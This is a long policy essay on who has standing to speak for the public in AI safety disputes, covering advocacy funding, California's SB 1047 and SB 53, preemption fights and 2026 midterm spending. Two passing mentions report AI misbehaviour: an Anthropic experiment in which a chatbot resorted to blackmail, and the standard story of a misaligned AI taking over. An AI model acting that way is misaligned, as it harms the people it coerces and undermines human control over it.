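| Trade associations | Member companies | Members' customers and workers, firms that never joined |
| Developers | Directors and shareholders | Most users, third parties |
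| Safety nonprofits | Usually a board, with donors holding much of the power | Nearly everyone they speak about |
| Unions | Members | Non-members, customers, patients |
| Parents' groups | Members, if the group has any | Other parents, children |
| Civil-rights groups | Members or a board, depending on the group | Many of the people they defend |

Elected officials have by far the strongest authorisation. Sacks and Krishnan were appointees, so theirs came through a president whom voters chose mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Authorisation also doesn't guarantee that officials protect people's interests. In Normal Tech, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that governments neglect pandemics because voters reward spending on relief more than on preparation. An official can ignore a rare disaster for years and still win elections.

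A trade association can fairly speak for its member companies. TechNet, for example, was entitled to tell a court what technology firms thought of the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. It has a much weaker claim to speak for a bakery that uses a chatbot and has never heard of TechNet. Developers' claims to represent their customers are weaker still. A business that buys Claude has agreed to a price and terms of use, but it hasn't endorsed Anthropic's opinion of SB 53. The purchase is good evidence that Anthropic has contact with businesses, but it doesn't authorize Anthropic to speak for them.

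Unions' claim to represent people is strongest on questions about work, because their members elect the leaders, pay for the organisation and often do the jobs in question. When a nurses' union describes what AI does on the wards, it speaks both as the nurses' chosen representative and as a group of people who do the work. The union has no special standing on engineered pathogens unless its members have given it a position on them, and it may not put patients first when their interests conflict with those of staff.

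When Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified to the Senate about their sons, they did not need anyone's permission because they were describing what had happened to their own families. But a parents' group that says parents want chatbots banned for teenagers is claiming to speak for other parents, who can reject that claim. Teenagers are the people most affected, but they cannot vote and in most cases cannot join the group.

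Some civil-rights groups have large memberships, while others are law offices that depend on donors. People often learn that a hiring program discriminates only after such a group has tested it, so they can't authorise the group to represent them beforehand. If authorisation always had to come first, they would have no one to speak for them. They can still judge the group afterwards by what it did in their name.

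Hardly anyone has authorised safety nonprofits to speak for them, so the nonprofits' best claim is that they act in people's interests. That depends on whether they are right about the danger. Some of their work doesn't claim to represent anyone. When METR measures how well AI performs on programming tasks, for example, readers should ask whether the measurement is accurate. A campaigner who says that humanity wants AI development to stop is claiming to speak for everyone, and polls suggest that most people don't want it to stop.

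### People who don't exist yet

Some safety advocates also claim to speak for future generations, who would never live if everyone died. This claim fails most of the tests, because future people can't authorise anyone or object, and nobody knows whom they will resemble. Lagerspetz argues that representation is a form of participation only when the represented can authorise someone. He would still allow a society to appoint a person to speak for the unborn, because this might lead to morally better decisions, but he doesn't think the unborn have a right to it.

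In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö denies that we can affect people who live several generations from now. He considers this good news for the all-affected principle, since leaving those people out then doesn't violate it.

People who speak for future generations can try to act in their interests but can't respond to their wishes, though Pitkin thought representatives should do both. A few of those interests are easy to guess, because almost anyone born in 2150 would prefer a world without a lingering engineered plague. It is much harder to guess whether they would have wanted a slower AI industry in 2027. Future people can't contradict a safety advocate who says they would have, or someone who expects AI to cure diseases and says they would want it as soon as possible.

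Advocates who fear a catastrophe within a decade or two don't need to argue that they speak for people not yet born, because almost everyone such a catastrophe would kill is already alive and able to disagree with them.

### Who works in AI safety, and who pays

Transformer reports that the AI safety field is concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and that colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. When the article appeared, Paul Christiano led safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and his wife was a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. He had earlier worked at OpenAI and founded the nonprofit from which METR grew. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such ties in good faith, but the ties at least look like conflicts of interest.

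Coefficient Giving has granted more than $205 million since January 2024 to nonprofits, universities and individuals working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". It is also the main funder of Transformer, which has disclosed this. Training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, depend on a few donors with similar views, partly because American federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research.

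A field that depends on a few donors may study what those donors find interesting. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for one kind of interpretability research "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The computer scientists Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described academics drifting into the same subject because students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund. Still, donors don't fully control the field, since the same donor paid for the benchmark by Narayanan, one of the field's best-known critics.

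Insiders have made the complaint too. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked about the movement's mistakes, they often mentioned insularity and too much reliance on theoretical argument, though they reached no consensus. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned AI system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. This suggests that safety experts' views vary more than outsiders tend to assume, but everyone interviewed already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest and most pessimistic groups, was available.

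David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, once listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual academic venues. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." That is close to what Krishnan suspected, although the people left out are other scientists rather than customers.

The AI safety field doesn't resemble the public very closely. Transformer reports that women are scarce in it, especially in technical jobs, even though a 2025 Seismic Foundation survey found them more than twice as concerned about AI as men. A March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. The field may be changing, since applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, but organisations that prefer to hire people they already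 know will change more slowly.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks accused donors of spending $1 billion to manufacture distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, one of the sceptics Krishnan had wanted safety groups to engage with. Weiss-Blatt mapped hundreds of organisations and linked much of their money to a few donors. She named Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation became Coefficient Giving; Jaan Tallinn of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted over the collapse of his exchange, FTX. By her count they had given more than $1 billion, with Moskovitz's organisation by far the largest donor.

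Weiss-Blatt's total covers efforts "to study or mitigate" existential risk, so it includes technical work such as interpretability research, which few members of the public will ever hear about. Sacks treated the whole amount as a public-relations budget. The Future of Life Institute, one of the best-known safety nonprofits, planned to spend $100,000 a month on online creators, or $1.2 million a year. That is about 0.1% of Weiss-Blatt's total, though it leaves out other groups' campaigns and the journalism that donors support, including Transformer.

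Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the donors' money had worked. In it, 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries also differ in their press, governments and recent economic history, so the gap doesn't show what the donors achieved. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which found small effects, are better evidence.

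Open Philanthropy replied that it values technological progress and supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, called the network more fragmented than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest. Weiss-Blatt insists it is top-down, not grassroots. Both could be right, because hundreds of organisations can disagree and still depend on the same few donors.

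Industry-funded advocacy has much the same weakness, because shop owners and office workers did not choose the people who run its political committees. Venture capitalists and AI executives fund Leading the Future, a network of committees that wants light regulation and claimed to have raised $140 million. Sacks has since launched a committee of his own. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump accuse "doomers" of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic.

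Investors and executives gain directly when their companies avoid a costly rule, while a philanthropist usually gains nothing from a grant to study AI. But the philanthropists Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, so they could benefit from a law that hurt its competitors more than Anthropic. A law that halted frontier development would cost them money, so it is hard to explain all their giving by self-interest.

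Company money can also affect research. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that this influenced which projects people were willing to start. Another former OpenAI researcher said claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. Readers who discount a safety nonprofit's report because of who paid for it should discount a developer's optimistic report for the same reason.

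### Whether "humanity" leaves people out

Critics on the left have a different objection to safety advocates speaking for everyone. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2025 that the dominant talk about AI safety "primarily serves the interests of technological institutions and stakeholders in high-income nations". Transformer wrote that the field includes few of the people AI has already hurt, such as women humiliated by fake sexual images and content moderators in Nairobi who view traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour.

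Akshyae Singh grew up in India and co-founded The Frame, a programme for people who make videos about AI safety. He shares the frustration. "Like, how do you know how I feel?" he asked about solutions designed without people like him.

The moderators in Nairobi have a stake in preventing extinction, as an advocate can point out, because it would kill them too. But they may not rank the dangers as a researcher in Berkeley does, or accept the same sacrifices to reduce them. A moderator might support slower AI development but want developers to pay for counselling first. Saward warns that a claim to speak for people can silence them, because an official who has heard advocates speak for humanity may see no need to ask anyone in Nairobi. Claiming to speak for humanity is also unusually safe, because humanity has no official body that could dispute the claim.

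Content moderators didn't choose Brookings to represent them either, so the critics' claims to speak for them should be examined in the same way. An association of content moderators that elects its leaders would have a better claim to represent them than Brookings or any safety group.

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, which promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides of the AI safety debate had polarised the field. She said policymakers either embrace AI safety or push back against it, just when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. If she is right, people already harmed by AI are neglected partly because two well-funded camps take up so much of officials' time.

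### Whether to build a broader movement

Safety advocates disagree about how to address their isolation. For years many of them deliberately avoided publicity, fearing that it would start a race to build the technology they were warning about. They had some reason to fear this, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* spread the warning widely but, according to Transformer, also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

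Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that turn up will decide what the laws contain. He wants safety advocates to ally with people who care about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, partly because those who are already suffering will fight hardest. He thinks their complaints result from the same problem that safety advocates fear, a small group of investors and executives gathering power without restraint.

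John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, worries most about extinction but is willing to approach the subject by "side roads" such as children's safety. Extinction came last among the public's concerns in the Seismic survey, so he and McCoy think it will get onto the agenda only if it is raised alongside other concerns.

Leicht draws the opposite lesson, fearing that a movement that took up every grievance about AI would drop the issue of extinction risk as soon as it became inconvenient. A ban on new data centres might draw crowds, but he doesn't think it is especially good policy. He thinks the safety field's main assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy popular movement could damage both. He admits that he has no solution to the "huge epistemic gap" between the insiders and everyone else.

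A coalition would help with authorisation, because a union brings members who chose its leaders. But those members have authorised only what the union stands for. The Future of Life Institute gathered labour unions, a conservative think tank and figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders behind a declaration that called for "Keeping Humans In Charge" and holding AI companies accountable. It would be a misuse of those signatures to present them as support for the view that AI will probably kill everyone. Leicht's worry therefore has some basis, since allies who make the movement more representative also have a right to change its priorities.

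Some groups hope to reach the public through online creators. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since launching its media programme. The Frame runs an eight-week fellowship in which experienced creators must devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, including job losses and catastrophe. Its class of about a dozen included seven women. One of them, Janet Oganah, was born in Kenya and has a mostly female audience in Africa, Britain and the United States. She said that visiting San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room".

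Paying creators is a good way for a group to be heard, but it gives viewers little influence over the group. ControlAI sponsored an episode of SciShow, a science programme by the YouTube star Hank Green, which drew 1.8 million views. Even Green didn't fully accept the sponsor's view, as he leans towards thinking it "silly" to expect AI to kill us. Alarming titles also attract more views. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail, and it flopped. When he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, the video reached 10 million views. The view count is little evidence of how many viewers agreed with the video.

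Strong language may also encourage violence. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race would be to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the wording. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home, and the man arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's online forum over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people a better outlet and that decades of climate activism produced little violence of this kind. That record is reassuring, but it may not carry over to AI, because climate campaigners have rarely told people that everyone might die within ten years.

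### Asking people directly

A developer can also ask members of the public directly what they want. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that seeks to involve the public in decisions about technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. Anthropic's staff had written the existing one. In the experiment, about 1,000 American adults proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

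The organisers kept statements that had support across opinion groups, merged duplicates and reworded the remaining ones for training. About half the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age, race and disability.

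Of Pitkin's meanings of representation, the exercise best satisfied resemblance, because the organisers had tried to match the mix of ages, sexes, incomes and regions in the United States. But all the participants lived in that country, and a rule that favours broad agreement can exclude a principle that matters enormously to a small minority. The participants also had no power over Anthropic, which chose the question and decided what to do with the answers. In March 2024 the company added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

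## How the dispute has shaped laws, elections and institutions

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. The bill aimed to prevent mass casualties and very damaging cyberattacks, the catastrophic risks that safety advocates put first.

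### Start-ups, SB 1047 and the fear of jail

Andreessen Horowitz, Krishnan's old firm, made a version of his argument 14 months before his post. In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said that holding investments in nearly 100 AI companies and working closely with their founders gave it "keen insight into this developing technology". The firm wanted government to regulate the AI that companies offer to consumers, but not its development.

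In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) described hundreds of conversations with start-up founders, large technology companies, academics and others. He had approached Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, in 2023, and when he wrote the response he was still waiting for detailed proposals from it and a16z. But he didn't mention hospitals, shops or other organisations that deploy AI, so his list has the same gap as the October 2025 exchange.

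One of the start-ups' two main objections was that the bill would cover them. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that more than 140 companies, including some in healthcare and finance, backed Y Combinator's letter against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz argued that many start-ups had raised more than $100 million and that anyone who modified a covered model would have to comply.

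The first point wrongly equates what a company raises with what it spends on training one model, and a company that spends $100 million on a single model isn't a small business in the usual sense. The second point was overstated. The passage on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that the firm quoted in its letter applied only above 3 × 10^25 operations, far more than a small company needs to adapt a chatbot. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) concludes that the firm misread the definition of a developer. The final bill covered fine-tuning only if it cost more than $10 million.

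The other objection was that founders could go to jail. Y Combinator warned that developers could be jailed "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". It was referring to a clause that required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, what harm a model might cause and whether their precautions might fail. Y Combinator's claim was false, because perjury in California means stating something you know to be false, and an honest prediction that turned out wrong wouldn't count.

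Andreessen Horowitz argued more carefully that company officers would have to swear to guesses about the size of possible harms, and that a prosecutor might later accuse them of leaving one out. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* described a hypothetical attacker who writes his own malicious code but uses a model to draft the email that tricks his victim, and suggested that the model's developer might then be investigated for perjury. A founder could reasonably dread such an investigation, even though it is a long way from a conviction. Brookings acknowledges that some people feared an ambitious prosecutor but notes that perjury charges are rare.

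In August 2024 legislators removed from the bill the penalty for perjury and the new state division that would have received the certificates. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", a more familiar legal standard. Brookings attributes some of the amendments to opposition caused by misreadings of the bill, so the start-ups' campaign changed it partly through a false claim.

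A better argument for deployers got less attention. The bill would have placed no duties on companies that had built products on a dangerous model, but they would have lost access if California's attorney general had persuaded a court to shut the model down.

### Newsom's veto

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, came closest to saying that the bill's supporters had the wrong priorities. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she called the bill "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and said it largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. She cited a paper by Sayash Kapoor and others on the lack of evidence about mass casualties. Krishnan later told safety groups to engage with sceptics including Kapoor. Wiener (2024) replied to Lofgren that he had first heard of her concerns when his staff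 received the letter.

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, helped to make critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He argued that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them, but would miss small specialised models that might be just as dangerous.

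Newsom didn't say that safety advocates were out of touch. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. But he had evidently picked up the critics' reasoning. He wanted rules to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", the exact words Lofgren had written seven weeks earlier. His point about deployment also resembles Andreessen Horowitz's, although the firm wanted lighter rules and Newsom said he wanted better ones.

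It is hard to tell whether this reasoning led Newsom to veto the bill, because he could have written the same message if he mainly wanted to protect a local industry. Earlier that month he had told a Salesforce conference that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", CBS News reported. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

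Better evidence came exactly a year after the veto, when Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills. California Legislature (2025) lists three advocacy groups as the bill's source, including Encode, the small nonprofit that OpenAI subpoenaed. Like the vetoed bill, SB 53 covers developers based on the size of their models, regardless of where anyone deploys them, so that feature can't have been an absolute bar. The new law mostly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it includes no compulsory audits or power to shut a model down. This lighter burden probably mattered more to Newsom than the point about deployment, though a duty to publish a plan also needs less tailoring to the setting than a duty to prevent harm.

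### Whether a small business has to comply

Later laws and bills on frontier models follow much the same pattern as SB 53:

| Law or bill | Whom it covers | Where the heaviest duties begin | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Same threshold | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | In force |
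| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Utah HB 286 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Revenue of at least $500 million | Died in the state Senate |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Same threshold | Sponsor rewriting it |

A dental clinic with 20 staff that pays for a chatbot to book appointments, for example, would have no duties under any of these laws, because it doesn't train a frontier model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a frontier developer is someone who "trained or initiated the training" of such a model. The clinic might pay slightly more for its chatbot if the developer passed on the cost of complying.

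Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a report on a new model, including developers with revenue below $500 million. The founders who opposed SB 1047 were therefore right that a start-up with few sales can fall under such a law, although it would first need enormous computing power to train its own very large model. Sacks and others overgeneralize when they describe frontier laws as a burden on small business, because the problem affects a few well-funded laboratories and not the millions of other firms.

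### Laws that do bind deployers

Laws that regulate AI according to where it is used, as Newsom recommended, are the ones that reach small firms. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Organizations using these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess the systems' effects, and tell people when a system was helping to make a decision about them. Firms with fewer than 50 employees could skip much of the paperwork if they didn't train the system on their own data, but they still had to notify people. The clinic's booking chatbot would have been exempt, but if the clinic had used a program to rank job applicants, it would have had to tell them.

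Businesses complained that Colorado's AI law demanded too much, and Governor Jared Polis had doubts even as he signed it. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over the law, but the state rewrote it before any court ruled. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

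No deployer ever had to comply with Colorado's original law. The argument that its supporters hadn't understood the burden on businesses clearly helped to change this outcome, more than it did any other in this dispute. But the law was meant to prevent discrimination, a concern of AI ethics researchers, rather than catastrophe, so officials who cite Colorado as proof that "doomers" harm small business are blaming the wrong people.

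The European Union's AI Act also gives duties to deployers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. They must follow the developer's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep records and tell workers about the system. Small employers have no general exemption. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported that July. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, a practical reason unrelated to who had been consulted. Complaints from businesses probably made the delay easier to agree on.

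### Who speaks for teenagers

Supporters and opponents of California's bills on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, both claimed to speak for users. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or posing similar dangers. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on technology, sponsored the bill on behalf of children and parents. Technology trade groups replied that the bill was so broad that teenagers would lose useful tools.

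In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064 because he feared it might amount to a total ban on minors using companion chatbots. He said adolescents needed to learn how to use AI safely. The same day he signed a milder bill, SB 243. Companies that run companion chatbots must now tell users that the chatbot is a machine if they might otherwise think it human, have a procedure for conversations about suicide, and remind children to take breaks. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law applies to companies of any size, including a two-person start-up that builds a companion on someone else's model, but it exempts chatbots used only for customer service, such as a dental clinic's.

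The people who spoke for families didn't agree either. Megan Garcia, who had sued Character.ai over her son's death, supported SB 243, while Common Sense Media withdrew its support after amendments weakened the bill. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 for a reason close to the industry's, so an argument about what users would lose seems to have affected the result. That result went against a child-safety group, but it would be odd to call its members out of touch with users, because their concern came from children already using the product. The critics' best point was that the bill's drafters had underestimated the drawbacks of their precautions, a mistake that people who know the users extremely well can also make.

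### Preemption in the name of small business

The administration and its allies in Congress have also tried to replace state AI laws altogether with federal law, which is called preemption. Supporters often say small businesses need preemption because they can't keep up with fifty sets of rules.

This argument did badly in its first big test. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). In December Trump issued an executive order that couldn't repeal state AI laws but made passing them riskier. It set up a task force to challenge them in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

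Federal pressure can stop a state AI bill without preemption, as a White House letter very likely did in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, proposed HB 286, which would have made the largest developers publish safety and child-protection plans. It passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, which then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia unseated a state senator in June with 69.5% of the vote. Krishnan's complaint does not fit Fiefia well, because he had worked in technology sales at Google and the software company Workday.

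Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, warned at a conference on 1 December that conflicting rules cost smaller businesses the most and might lead some services to leave a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His example was that some state laws require websites to verify users' ages while others restrict the data needed to do it. This is a sensible complaint, and a company with three employees would find such conflicts harder to deal with than Google would.

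But the leading federal bill would do little about it. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026, would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It would leave in place state rules for deployers and users, and state protections for children. Schruers's own example would therefore mostly survive, as would laws like Colorado's. The bill would mainly relieve companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations, which small businesses don't do.

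CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it doesn't measure what small firms spend on lawyers.

State officials from both parties object for a different reason. In June, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze on state AI laws in a House discussion draft. Fiefia, who signed it, told the December conference that "three years is a lifetime in AI". A safety group complained that a draft by Trahan and Obernolte did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

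The small-business argument has accompanied every attempt at preemption, but it hasn't yet persuaded Congress to pass one.

### New names and a voluntary accord

In his veto message, Newsom praised the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested frontier models, for its evidence-based work. Less than a year later, in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He made the centre the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, but the change did nothing comparable for people who only use AI. Lutnick didn't accuse the old staff of ignoring businesses, but the change fits Krishnan's later view that officials should work more closely with people who build and sell AI.

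Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris against "hand-wringing about safety". The timing makes American influence look likely, but ministers explained the change by saying the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and wouldn't deal with bias or freedom of speech. This is nearly the opposite of what Lofgren had asked for, since a government that thought safety researchers cared too much about remote disasters and too little about everyday harms would have told them to study bias more.

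The word "safety" had become a political liability, but much of the institutes' work remained politically acceptable, and in both countries they kept testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

After incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026, the White House wanted some safeguards of its own. On September 29th Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to reports by the Associated Press and NDTV Profit that month. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

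The administration made its main agreement on AI safety with five developers and a chip maker, although its adviser had told safety groups to talk to people "using, selling, adopting AI". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any hospital, small business, union, parents' group or safety nonprofit. Safety advocates were not a party to the agreement, but they had wanted outside auditing for years, so their ideas had some influence. The incidents and the companies' own warnings are a much more likely explanation for the accord than any change of mind about who was out of touch.

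### Leading the Future and Public First

The dispute also led to heavy spending in the 2026 midterms, when two networks of super PACs took opposite sides on AI regulation. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, whose donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light federal rules, while Public First wanted stricter ones. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it be spent on elections. Both networks therefore had close ties to developers, and neither was a movement of small businesses or ordinary users.

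Their biggest contest was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him and Public First spent $15 million to support him. Sledge counted a combined $21.3 million from federal records, over two-fifths of what the networks spent on all primaries. Bores lost the Democratic nomination to Micah Lasher in June.

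The network on his side spent nearly twice as much as the one against him, so *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) is misleading when it says that Big Tech's money "buried" him. The result also doesn't show that voters disliked his law, since a primary depends on much else, including what people think of the other candidate. But the race showed other legislators that writing an AI law could attract millions of dollars in opposition spending, which was part of Leading the Future's plan.

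The winners also lost support from some of their donors. OpenAI's employees objected strongly, and Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). He has an obvious reason to say so, but the donors' withdrawal suggests he was partly right.

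### What the November results show

Both networks claimed success in November. Leading the Future, which opposes regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit published its count. Public First said it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. On those figures, Leading the Future had the higher win rate, 85% against 59%.

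The comparison means little, because Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the same tactic by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Giving small sums to safe candidates brings a high win rate and perhaps some gratitude from the winners. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

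The industry's supporters generally lost when they took a risk. Leading the Future and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million to help Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who campaigned for more protection for children online. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* lists two more defeats, in Montana and North Carolina, where the network had spent over $500,000 supporting Republican House candidates. Several Republicans backed by Public First also lost.

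Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida but ended up supporting state AI rules that the network's donors opposed.

The best news for safety advocates was that two candidates who had written AI laws won House seats with Public First's help. They were Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI Act and made his record on AI central to his campaign. But Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, a landslide so large that many of them would have won whatever they thought about AI.

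### Votes about data centres and votes about safety

Voters could express an opinion more directly on data centres. Forty-three cities voted to restrict their construction. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, appealed to unease about data centres in their campaigns. But people can vote against a data centre without having an opinion on whether AI could escape human control.

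Exit polls don't separate these motives well. NBC asked voters how important "AI and data centers" were to their choice, and more than half said the two weighed heavily. Someone who feared extinction and someone who feared a higher electricity bill would have given the same answer. Concern about jobs is even harder to isolate. After the election, Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive group in the House, promised to protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires", which combines jobs with nearly every other complaint about AI.

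A few candidates did bring up the advocates' main fear. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their own products could cause human extinction. He used the warning mainly to criticise the rich men who had given it. Leicht worries about this kind of alliance.

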